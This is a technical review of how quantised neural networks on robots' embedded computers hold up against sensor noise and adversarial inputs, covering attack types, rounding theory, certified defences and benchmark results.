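# Robustness of On-Device Robot Perception to Adversarial Inputs and Sensor Noise

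## Perception on a robot's own computer, and how its inputs go wrong

Robot perception software turns sensor readings into estimates the robot can act on, such as the distance to a wall or the position of a person. Neural networks now do much of this work. Many robots run them on a small onboard computer, called an embedded computer, which can be anything from a milliwatt microcontroller to a module with its own graphics processor. Most networks built for servers are too large and too slow for these computers, so engineers compress them first.

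A corruption is an unintended degradation of a network's input, such as sensor noise, blur, glare, rain or missing points from a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). For example, a delivery robot that turns into low sun may fail to detect the kerb. An adversarial example is an input that somebody altered on purpose to make the network err. Changes to a warehouse robot's camera image can make its detector miss a pallet even when they are too faint for a person to notice. Engineers compare a network's clean accuracy, the share of correct outputs on ordinary inputs, with its robust accuracy, the share on corrupted or attacked inputs. Evidence is uneven on how compression affects the gap between the two and on which defences a small computer can run.

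### One camera frame, from lens to motor

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in the survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), divide the path of an image in a self-driving vehicle into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application. The scheme works equally well for a small drone, such as one that has to keep a fixed distance from a walking person.

Light passes through the lens and falls on an array of photosensitive elements. These elements cannot distinguish colours, so a filter covers them, usually with one red, one blue and two green cells in every block of four. A readout circuit converts the analogue measurements into numbers, which form a RAW image (*ILLRAW*, 2026). Many sensors read the array line by line, so the top and bottom of a frame record slightly different moments. The RAW image already contains noise. *FreqAdapt* (2026), which like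 *ILLRAW* studies object detection in RAW images, attributes this noise to the random arrival of photons and to the readout electronics, and adds that heat can produce "hot" pixels with false values.

An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours, reduces the number of bits per pixel, suppresses noise and sharpens edges. It may also crop, shrink or compress the picture. These steps remove some kinds of degradation but introduce others. Filling in colours can leave artefacts, and a noise filter can erase a thin cable. Application software also sends commands back to the camera, for instance to change the exposure, so a bright light in one frame can affect how the camera records the next.

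The software then resizes the image to the network's fixed input size. On an embedded computer, the network is usually quantised, which means it stores and computes its numbers with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 32. A drone's person-detector might use 8 bits, storing each weight as one of 256 integers. Post-training quantisation rounds a trained network's numbers without retraining it, while quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during training. Both methods add small rounding errors.

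A tracker or filter links the network's outputs from frame to frame. *NanoCockpit* (Cereda, Giusti and Palossi, 2026) describes a person-following drone in which the network estimates the person's position, a Kalman filter weighs each new estimate against the motion so far, and a controller sets the drone's velocity to keep it 1.5 metres in front of the person. The table lists ordinary degradation at each stage alongside the kinds of interference that Kühr and colleagues catalogue.

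| Stage | Ordinary degradation | What an attacker could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Low sun, shadow, rain, fog | Printed or projected patterns, stickers, shaped objects |
| Lens and sensor | Photon and readout noise, hot pixels, blur | Light aimed at the camera or timed to its readout; sound or electromagnetic interference |
| Image processor and resizing | Colour artefacts, lost detail | Data on the camera's cable; content that appears only after scaling |
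| Network | Rounding error | Pixel values in memory, given prior access to the software |
| Tracker and controller | Late or missing frames | The timing of frames |

An error that enters early may disappear before it reaches the motors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, describe when errors pass from one module to the next and stress that fooling a component does not guarantee harm to the system. Combining the camera with another sensor can suppress a false detection. But a tracker fills gaps between detections, so it can turn an error that appears in most frames into one that persists in all of them. Motion prediction can then extend a false object at medium range into a predicted collision close by.

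### Why the network runs on board

Of the reasons to run perception on board, delay has the clearest measurements. Cereda and colleagues measured 30 milliseconds from image capture to controller when the network ran on the drone, and 137 to 169 milliseconds when the drone sent its images over Wi-Fi to a remote computer. At two metres per second, the drone travels about 6 centimetres during the on-board delay and 27 to 34 centimetres during the remote delay. Still, the drone followed a person more closely with the remote network running at its highest frame rate than with the small on-board network. The remote network had seven times as many parameters.

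A robot cannot use a remote network when its connection drops. Google DeepMind (2025) gave intermittent or absent connections as a reason for its first on-board vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The description of that model's successor, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, repeats the point. There is less evidence for a privacy benefit. NVIDIA, which sells the Jetson line of embedded computers, advertises better privacy for models that run locally. Pictures of a home that never leave the robot cannot leak from a server, but a robot with an on-board network may still upload recordings for other purposes.

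### Two classes of hardware

Nano-drones weigh a few tens of grams and leave under a tenth of a watt for computing. Cereda and colleagues found that the 27-gram Crazyflie appears in more than 65 per cent of publications on nano-quadrotors from the last five years, so evidence about this class of hardware comes largely from one aircraft. The Crazyflie's vision board carries a GAP8 chip, while a separate microcontroller keeps the drone level. Larger robots more often carry a Jetson-class module. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) used recorded orchard video to time a fruit detector on the Jetson Orin Nano Super, the smallest current Jetson developer kit.

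| | GAP8 on a nano-drone | Jetson Orin Nano Super |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 512 kB and 64 kB on the chip, 8 MB beside it | 8 GB |
| Power | Under 0.1 W | 7–25 W |
| Example network | Person-position network, 304,000 parameters, 160 × 96 pixels | Fruit detector, 640 × 640 pixels |
| Time per frame | 30 ms from camera to controller | 13–15 ms for an image already in memory |
| Frame rate | Up to 48 per second | 45–54 per second with video decoding and tracking |

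The times are not directly comparable, since the drone's figure includes image capture and the Jetson's does not. The difference in memory matters more. The Jetson module has roughly 16,000 times as much memory as the chip's main on-chip store, and the two devices run networks of very different complexity at similar frame rates. Heavier networks slow the small chip. The review *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) puts complex ones on a GAP8 at 6 to 18 frames per second, with more than 55 milliseconds of delay, and estimates that the drone must correct its balance 30 to 80 times for each visual update. Frame rates on Jetson modules show a similar spread. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports that a detector of small objects in aerial images runs at 24 frames per second and 11.4 watts on an Orin Nano,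 and at 65 frames per second on the larger AGX Orin.

Newer hardware eases these limits but does not remove them. The GAP9, successor to the GAP8, has 1.5 MB of main on-chip memory and averages 60 milliwatts at full speed, according to *Tiny-DroNeRF* (2026). Its neural accelerator handles only integers, so a network must be quantised before it can run there. Quantisation to integers is optional on the Jetson. Dimitrovski and colleagues found that 8-bit post-training quantisation was little faster than 16-bit numbers, and they used 16 bits for the full video system. At the top of the range, NVIDIA's AGX Thor kit has 128 GB of memory and draws 40 to 130 watts. NVIDIA (2026) also announced an Orin Nano 2 in August, with twice the inference performance of its predecessor, but Verdict reports that it has the same 8 GB of memory and will be released in the first half of 2027.

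Sensors also use power. *Multi-modal On-Device Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation on Ultra-low-power MCUs* (2025) lists 80 milliwatts for a nano-drone's camera and 313 milliwatts for a small depth sensor. The depth sensor draws more than three times as much power as the processor, so adding one to cross-check the camera shortens flight time.

Specifications and short timing runs also flatter a computer that has other work to do. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, survey what prevents large general-purpose networks from running reliably on robots. They name eight barriers:

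- the delay of aligning several sensors in time
- operations that suit the chip badly
- shared memory
- energy and heat
- drift over long deployments
- missing safety guarantees
- operating-system scheduling
- communication

Their central argument is that these barriers interact, so that shrinking the network relieves only part of the problem.

A server's graphics processor has its own memory, with bandwidth in terabytes per second, whereas the network, cameras and control software on an embedded module typically share 25 to 204 gigabytes per second. Grover and colleagues cite controllers that slow from about 30 updates per second when run alone to between 6 and 12 under realistic sensor load. They also cite heat that cuts sustained throughput by as much as 60 per cent, and scheduling delays of 5 to 20 milliseconds on Jetson-class machines. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven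 billion parameters, needs about 14 GB of memory at 16 bits. At 4 bits its weights would take about 3.5 GB, which is why quantisation is attractive on an 8 GB module.

These figures come from many studies, mostly of networks far larger than a fruit detector. The worst figures may not apply to a small network, but the mechanism does. Dimitrovski and colleagues fixed the clock speeds and ran a fan, which is good laboratory practice but creates easier conditions than those inside a sealed robot in summer. A defence that adds a few milliseconds on a cool, idle board may miss its deadline on a warm one that is also processing lidar.

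### Kinds of attack and kinds of test

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) separates digital attacks, which change pixel values, from physical attacks, which change objects or light in the world. The best-known physical attack is the adversarial patch, a visible printed or displayed pattern that makes a network err when it appears in the scene. An example would be a poster on a warehouse wall that makes a robot's detector report an open doorway.

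Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the network, which an attacker could get by copying the network file from a purchased robot vacuum cleaner. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs or has no access to the network at all. For example, someone could note which cardboard shapes make a delivery robot stop without knowing anything about its software. Kühr and colleagues add a "grey-box" category for partial knowledge.

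In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the alteration on one network and uses it against another. This is an obvious way to attack compressed networks, because the full-size original is often public. For example, an attacker could compute a pattern on a downloadable 32-bit detector and show it to a drone that runs an 8-bit version. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the alteration to defeat it. If a robot blurs every image before detection, the attacker looks for a pattern that still works after blurring.

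Adaptive attacks matter because a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Many white-box methods follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the network's error fastest. Rounding or preprocessing can make the gradient vanish or become erratic, so the attack fails even though inputs that would fool the network exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can make a defence, or quantisation itself, look protective when it has only blocked one way of finding those inputs.

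Perception tests are either open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test uses fixed recordings. For example, engineers might run stored orchard video through a detector and count the apples it misses. In a closed-loop test, the robot acts on the network's output, and its actions change what it senses next. A drone that misjudges a person's position turns the wrong way, and the person may be missing from its next picture. The drone may also recover, because one bad estimate among 48 in a second may not move it far.

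### The average case and the worst case

A good score on robustness to noise does not imply a good score on robustness to attack, or the reverse. Suppose a network *f* is given a clean image *x* whose correct answer is *y*, and *L* measures the size of its error. Noise robustness concerns the average of *L*(*f*(*x* + *n*), *y*) when *n* is drawn from the disturbances a sensor is likely to produce, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the maximum of *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*) over every alteration *d* within a stated limit. For faint digital changes, the limit is usually on how much each pixel's value may change. For a patch, it is the area the pattern may cover.

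An attacker can shift a network's calculations far more than random noise that changes each pixel by the same amount. Suppose one unit in a network sums all 15,360 pixels of a 160 × 96 image, with weights of equal size and mixed sign. If noise randomly moves each pixel up or down by one grey level, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically shifts by about √15,360, or 124, times the size of one weight. An attacker who chooses the direction for every pixel can shift the total by 15,360 times the size of one weight. Real networks are more complicated, but the example suggests why thousands of noisy test frames may never come near the input an attacker would look for.

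A certified defence comes with a proof that no alteration to the input within a stated limit, even the worst one, changes the output. Heavy fog, which is not an attack, can alter an image by far more than that limit, and the proof then gives no assurance about the robot's output.

### Five questions for any claimed defence

1. Did the testers use the compressed network that the robot will run? A result for the 32-bit original does not automatically carry over to its 8-bit version.

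2. Did the attacker know of the defence? If not, the result may reflect gradient masking, or simply an attack aimed at something else.

3. Did the testers measure time and energy on the target computer? A desktop graphics card hides the limits of shared memory, heat and battery, and the cost of a defence on the embedded computer is a matter for measurement.

4. Was the robot acting on the output? An open-loop score counts wrong outputs, and the tracker and controller decide how many of them become wrong movements.

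5. What did the defence cost on clean inputs? Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them, can lower clean accuracy, and a robot meets ordinary inputs nearly all the time.

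## What theory says about compression, noise and guarantees

A quantised network rounds its numbers on every frame. Simple arithmetic determines whether this rounding absorbs or enlarges a disturbance, and how much the effects of noise and an attack differ. Most of the theory covers networks that classify images, which is a simpler task than detecting objects or estimating a person's position.

### Rounding can erase a small change or enlarge it

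A uniform quantiser rounds each number to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced levels. Many compressed networks first limit each unit's output, called its activation, to the range 0 to 6. With *b* bits there are 2ᵇ levels, spaced Δ = 6/(2ᵇ − 1) apart, and the quantiser rounds an activation *a* to *q*(*a*) = Δ × round(*a*/Δ). The spacing Δ is about 0.0235 at 8 bits and 0.4 at 4 bits.

Suppose a faint change in the camera image raises one activation by 0.008. The result depends on where the activation started.

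| Activation before and after the change | After 8-bit rounding | After 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 → 1.013 | 1.012 → 1.012 | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| 0.995 → 1.003 | 0.988 → 1.012 | 0.8 → 1.2 |

In the first row, the change disappears. In the second row, it crosses a rounding threshold and grows to a full step, which is three times the original change at 8 bits and fifty times at 4 bits.

Coarser rounding makes these jumps rarer as well as larger. If activations were spread evenly across the range, a rise of 0.008 would cross a threshold 34 per cent of the time at 8 bits and 2 per cent at 4 bits. The average change after rounding would be 0.008 in both cases. An attacker can try to exceed this average by searching for inputs that push many activations over a threshold at once.

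Real activations are not evenly distributed, so the net effect has to be measured. In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) attacked 128 small photographs with changes of 1 to 8 grey levels per pixel value and compared the first layer's activations on clean and attacked images. Rounding to 3 bits reduced the difference for weak attacks but increased it for attacks above about three grey levels.

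### How errors grow from layer to layer

A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If the layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is that matrix's largest singular value, as *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) notes. The constant for a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.2 can therefore enlarge a disturbance up to 38 times, while twenty with a constant of 0.9 shrink it to 12 per cent of its original size or less. Random disturbances rarely come near this limit because they seldom line up with the most sensitive direction of every layer.

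Lin and colleagues use this growth to explain why quantised networks can be easier to attack. A disturbance may be small enough in the image for rounding to erase it, yet large enough several layers later for rounding to enlarge it further. Their method, Defensive Quantization, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

(*β*/2) × Σ ‖*W*ᵀ*W* − *I*‖²

Here *W* is a layer's weight matrix, *I* is the identity matrix, *β* sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over all layers. The penalty is zero when every singular value equals 1, so training pushes each layer towards passing disturbances on without amplifying them, which makes rounding more likely to erase them. The method changes only the training, so it adds no computation on the robot. The networks resisted a one-step attack better than the ordinary 32-bit network, but a many-step attack of 8 grey levels still cut their accuracy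 to 4 per cent unless the training also included attacked images.

Rounding the weights adds an error of its own. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, write the rounded weights as *W* + Δ*W* and the attacked input as *x* + Δ*x*. The change in a layer's output is then

(*W* + Δ*W*)(*x* + Δ*x*) − *Wx* = *W*Δ*x* + Δ*Wx* + Δ*W*Δ*x*.

The first term comes from the attack alone and the second from rounding alone. Song and colleagues drop the third as negligible, which is reasonable at 8 bits but doubtful at 1 or 2 bits, where Δ*W* can be nearly as large as *W*. They use the Lipschitz constant of Δ*W* to measure how much harm the rounding can do.

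They also found that adversarially trained networks lost accuracy faster than ordinary ones as the number of bits fell. They suggest this happens because adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes without leaving room for rounding. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021), however, used the same measure to choose quantisation settings for each layer, and restored adversarially trained networks to the robustness they had at full precision.

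### A geometric argument for coarse weights

Coarse weights might also protect a network, because they limit how finely it can divide the space of possible images. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, turn this idea into a formula. A classifier divides the space into regions, with one class per region, and an attack succeeds when it moves an image across the nearest boundary. The model makes four assumptions:

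- The possible inputs fill a cube with *n* dimensions, one for each pixel value.
- The regions are identical regular simplices, the *n*-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle.
- With *q*-bit weights, each edge of a region has length √*n* × 2⁻*q*, a limit taken from earlier work on networks with coarse weights.
- The images lie evenly throughout each region.

The average distance from an image to the nearest boundary is then roughly a region's volume divided by its surface area, or 1/(2^(*q*+½) × *n*^(3/2)), so each extra bit halves the distance. In the model, the share of clean accuracy that remains after an attack of length *ε* is at least (1 − *ε*/*h*)ⁿ, where *h* is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside a region.

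The formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. For images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels and 1-bit weights, it gives an average distance of about 0.000016. In tests on a network with 100 hidden units, Gorsline and colleagues found a "critical attack strength" at which the number of bits made almost no difference to accuracy. That attack had a length of 0.28, about 17,000 times the model's average distance. Below the critical strength, more bits raised accuracy because finer boundaries separate similar classes. Above it, more bits lowered accuracy, as the model predicts.

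This does not directly contradict the findings of Lin and colleagues, who rounded activations, because Gorsline and colleagues rounded only weights. The evidence for the protective effect is weaker, though. Gorsline and colleagues used a single one-step white-box attack, and they suggest gradient masking as one possible reason for their best results. A stronger attack, or one transferred from another network, would help to show whether the margins are wider or the attack failed to find adversarial inputs that exist.

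### Why noise has to be so much larger than an attack

A linear classifier computes a score *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* from an image *x* with *n* pixel values and chooses a class by the score's sign. The smallest attack that changes the sign moves the image parallel to *w* by a distance *D* = |*f*(*x*)|/‖*w*‖. Random noise moves the image in a random direction, given by a vector *v* of length 1, and only the component of *v* along *w* affects the score. The squares of *v*'s components along *n* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a typical component has a size of about 1/√*n*. The noise therefore needs a length of about √*n* × *D* to change the sign.

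A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is 388, compared with 124 for the smaller grey image in the earlier example.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that nearly the same ratio holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between two classes is almost flat around the image. They also showed that the ratio falls to √(*n*/*m*) if the attacker can choose the worst change within *m* randomly selected directions. An attacker confined to 1 per cent of the directions therefore needs only ten times the minimum change, which may still be too faint to see. In tests on four image classifiers, the average ratio stayed within 10 per cent of the prediction.

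The theorem does not cover stickers, which also confine an attacker to part of the picture, because a sticker's pixels are not a random selection of directions. Sensor noise is sometimes more complex than the noise in the theorem. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to sparse, correlated and quantisation noise, which are closer to hot pixels, banding and rounding.

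### Why the two kinds of robustness still move together

A network's tolerance to noise and its tolerance to attacks can be closely linked even if one is much larger than the other. If noise must be 388 times as long as an attack to cause an error, a network that tolerates twice as much noise should also tolerate an attack twice as long. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for this link in a linear classifier. If the classifier errs on a share *μ* of the noisy copies of an image, and the noise has standard deviation *σ* in each pixel value, the nearest error lies at distance −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*) from the image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

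With *σ* = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. In an image with 3,072 values, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, so a typical noisy copy is about 24 times as far from the original as the nearest error is. The neural networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this relationship between error rate and distance.

A second result applies to any classifier. If the classifier errs on a share *μ* of noisy copies, with *μ* below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*) of an error. With *σ* = 0.1, reducing the error rate from 1 per cent to one in a million only raises this bound from 0.23 to 0.48. Even a classifier with a very low error rate on noisy frames therefore has errors close to at least half of those frames.

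Training experiments partly confirmed the link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks. Networks trained on Gaussian noise resisted attacks somewhat better, and adversarially trained networks coped better with noise and blur. But both kinds of training made networks worse in fog and low contrast. On the most severe contrast test, an adversarially trained network scored 55.3 per cent, compared with 85.7 per cent for an ordinary one. The link therefore applies to noise-like corruptions, and it cannot replace tests in the weather a robot will operate in.

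Ford and colleagues also re-examined several published defences that other researchers had already broken, including reduced colour depth and JPEG compression. None improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. A noise test takes much less work than an adaptive attack, so it is a useful first check for a new defence, though passing it is only weak evidence that the defence works.

Errors on clean images are a poorer guide to adversarial errors. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) found that, in a controlled visual task, ordinary test errors clustered near the true boundary between classes, where people also struggle, while adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere. Restricting the attacker to images the task could naturally produce removed 90 per cent of adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

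### Randomised smoothing

The link between noise and attack can also yield a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, run it on many noisy copies of an image and output the class that it returns most often. If that class has probability *p* above one half under Gaussian noise of standard deviation *σ*, no change to the image shorter than

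*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed output. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28 and *R* is about 0.32.

The proof uses the worst case for a given change, which is a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to the change. For that classifier, a change of length *d* lowers the probability of the winning class from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*). In the example, a change of 0.2 lowers it from 90 to about 69 per cent, so the class still wins. At 0.32 it reaches 50 per cent and the guarantee ends. Ford and colleagues use the same formula for the nearest error, with *μ* = 1 − *p*.

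On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.32 can alter one value by 82 grey levels, or every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by about a fifth of a grey level. A 32 × 32 pixel patch that shifts each value by half the scale has a length of nearly 28. The guarantee therefore covers faint changes but not a visible patch.

The smoothing theorem places no conditions on the classifier, so it holds for a compressed network, such as an 8-bit one, provided that the noisy copies of the input run through that same network. It covers only classification, so a network that outputs a person's coordinates would need a different theorem.

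Accuracy falls as the certified radius grows. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.5, with 67 per cent clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, they certified 12 per cent, with 44 per cent clean accuracy.

Time is the greater obstacle on a robot. Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so the method has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 passes to certify each image, which took 110 seconds on a desktop graphics card. Predicting a class without computing its radius needs fewer passes, but the method abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 passes, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000.

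On an embedded computer that needs 72 milliseconds per pass, 100 passes take 7.2 seconds and 1,000 take 72. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel about 7 metres before a vote of 100 passes ended. Using fewer passes also reduces the largest radius that smoothing can certify. With *σ* = 0.25 and a permitted failure rate of 0.1 per cent, 100 passes certify a radius of at most about 0.38, even if the vote is unanimous. Smoothing is therefore more practical as an offline test of a network than as a defence that runs on every frame.

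### Certified defences against patches

A patch can change its pixels by any amount but covers only part of the image. One type of certified patch defence exploits that limit by using a network whose internal features each depend on only a small window of the image. If the patch is *p* pixels wide, each window is *r* pixels wide and neighbouring windows start *s* pixels apart, the patch can affect at most ⌈(*p* + *r* − 1)/*s*⌉ features in each direction. For a 32-pixel patch, 17-pixel windows and a spacing of 8 pixels, the maximum is 6. A vote or a cap on each feature's influence can then keep those features from deciding the result. This method is fast but less accurate, because no feature covers the whole object.

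The alternative, used by a defence called PatchCleanser, is to cover the patch. PatchCleanser runs an ordinary network on many copies of the image, each with a mask in a different place. It chooses the masks so that at least one will completely hide a patch of the stated size, wherever the patch is. If all the answers agree, it accepts them. If they differ, it adds a second mask to each copy whose answer differs from the majority, to find out whether the first mask had hidden the patch. The guarantee holds for an image if the network answers correctly under every pair of masks. Accuracy stays high, but the network has to run many times for each image.

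*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. The first layers use small windows and run once. The method then masks their output, so only the remaining layers run repeatedly. Moving the point where the network splits trades speed against robustness. The table gives results on ImageNet for one square patch that covers 2 per cent of the image and may appear anywhere.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
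|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B network) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchGuard (small windows) | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, a fast version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

The fast version runs almost as fast as the undefended network and about 90 times as fast as the most robust PatchCleanser, but its certified accuracy is 17 percentage points lower. Xiang and colleagues ran their timing tests on a desktop graphics card in batches of four images, whereas a robot usually processes each frame as it arrives. For an embedded computer, the ratio of defended to undefended speed is therefore more informative than the number of images per second.

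A limit on patch size is also less useful for a moving robot than for a photograph, because a patch fills more of the image as the robot approaches it. A square patch that covers 2 per cent of a 224 × 224 image is about a seventh as wide as the image. With a 60-degree field of view, a square sign 30 centimetres wide exceeds that limit once the robot comes within about 1.8 metres. The certification procedure also requires the correct answer, so certified accuracy is an estimate from labelled test images, and the robot does not learn whether the proof holds for the current frame.

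### Why a proof may not survive quantisation

Formal verification tries to prove a property of the network itself, for instance that no change within a stated limit alters its output. Most verification tools treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers. A small example shows how rounding can undo such a proof. Let a network choose between "clear" and "obstacle" by comparing two scores:

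- clear = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.34*x*₂
- obstacle = 0.66*x*₁

When both inputs are within 0.01 of 1, "clear" always scores higher than "obstacle", at roughly 0.68 to 0.66. Rounding the weights to one decimal place gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, which makes "obstacle" score higher for every one of those inputs. The proof was correct for the original network, but it does not apply to the rounded one.

Whether a network meets a specification can depend on its numerical precision. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) reports that Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) built a network with this problem, then observed it in networks used in practice. Even a proof that assumes exact real-number arithmetic may not hold for the 32-bit version of a network. Jia and Rinard exploited tiny rounding differences to find adversarial examples for a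 32-bit network that had passed verification under that assumption.

A proof for the original model can still help if it includes a margin. If quantisation never moves either score by more than *e*, a proven lead of more than 2*e* survives it. A reliable *e* is hard to find because worst-case rounding errors can grow through the layers, as adversarial perturbations do.

A more direct approach is to verify the quantised network exactly as the chip computes it, but this is harder for existing tools. A standard unit in a real-valued network has two straight pieces, "off" and "on". Once a tool has fixed which units are on, the whole network is linear and fast methods apply. Those methods become very inefficient for an 8-bit unit, which is a staircase with up to 256 flat steps. Verifiers therefore translate the computation into logical constraints on individual bits. Henzinger and colleagues made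 this more than a thousand times faster on two robustness benchmarks by fixing values known in advance, using as few bits as possible for each variable and removing redundant calculations. Such tools can still handle only small networks.

The theoretical difficulty of verifying neural networks has been a source of confusion. Verifying a real-valued network against linear constraints is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks against specifications about individual bits is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder still, and they attributed the extra difficulty to quantisation.

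Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, dispute that reading. They attribute the increase to the richer specification language, and prove that the problem remains NP-complete under both kinds of specification when the arithmetic precision is fixed. This result applies to a robot whose chip always computes with 8 bits, so quantisation does not move its verification into a harder complexity class, though it does not make verification easy either.

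Training can make a network easier to verify. Interval bound propagation calculates lower and upper limits on every unit's output, layer by layer, for all permitted inputs at once. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) includes quantisation in this calculation during training. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) addresses attacks that flip bits in the stored network instead of altering the image, which proofs about inputs do not cover.

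## Attacks on compressed networks in software experiments

Theory does not settle whether rounding will absorb or enlarge an attack on a particular network. Between 2019 and 2024, several groups tested this in software by altering stored images, passing them to networks at different bit-widths and counting the correct answers. Because all the attacks were digital, the results measure how fragile a network is but not how easily somebody could fool a robot. The results also depend heavily on the choice of attack. One 8-bit network kept 82 per cent accuracy in one test and 6 per cent in another.

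### How the standard attacks search for an error

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual white-box attack. It looks for the alteration that makes the network's error *L* as large as possible while every pixel value stays within a limit *ε* of the original. Starting from an image *x*₀ close to the original, it repeats the step

*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + *α* × sign(∇*L*(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*)))

The sign function reduces the gradient ∇*L* to +1, −1 or 0 for each pixel value, and *α* is the size of the step. The clip operation limits the total change in each value to *ε*. With a limit of 8 grey levels and steps of 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 and always has a positive gradient goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size *ε*.

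If the gradient for a pixel is zero, PGD does not change that pixel. Query-based attacks avoid this problem by using the network's outputs. Square needs only the class scores. It changes a random square of the image, keeps the change if the error grows, and uses smaller squares as the search goes on. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) also uses the scores, but estimates a gradient from them by slightly raising and lowering one pixel value. The Boundary attack and GeoDA need only the final class. Boundary starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. GeoDA treats the nearby boundary between classes as a flat surface.

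DeepFool and the common form of the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest change that causes an error, so they tend to stop just past the decision boundary. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the nearest boundary, and the Square attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack has almost no settings to tune, so a tester is less likely to weaken it by accident.

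### One 8-bit network, many scores

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested ten attacks and six defences on three small networks. One sorts 32 × 32 photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, one decides whether a 96 × 96 image contains a person, and one recognises four diseases of coffee plants. They made 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the networks by post-training quantisation for TensorFlow Lite Micro, a library for running networks on microcontrollers, and used a development board with an Arm Cortex-M chip. Quantisation barely reduced accuracy on clean images. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, from 88.3 per cent at 32 bits to 87.5 per cent at 8 bits.

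The white-box attacks need an exact gradient, which this number format does not provide. Costa and Pinto therefore computed those attacks on the 32-bit network and tested the resulting images on the quantised networks. They ran the query-based attacks both this way and directly on the quantised networks. The table gives the accuracy of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network. For attacks marked L∞, the size of the change to an image is the largest change to any pixel value, and for those marked L2, it is the total length of the change.

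| Attack | What the attacker uses | Direct attack on the 8-bit network | Transfer from the 32-bit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Class scores | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square-L∞ | Class scores | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Square-L2 | Class scores | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Boundary | Final class | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | Final class | 13.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepFool | Full 32-bit network | – | 78.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner-L2 | Full 32-bit network | – | 75.7% |
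| AutoAttack | Full 32-bit network | – | 9.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner-L∞ | Full 32-bit network | – | 5.6% |

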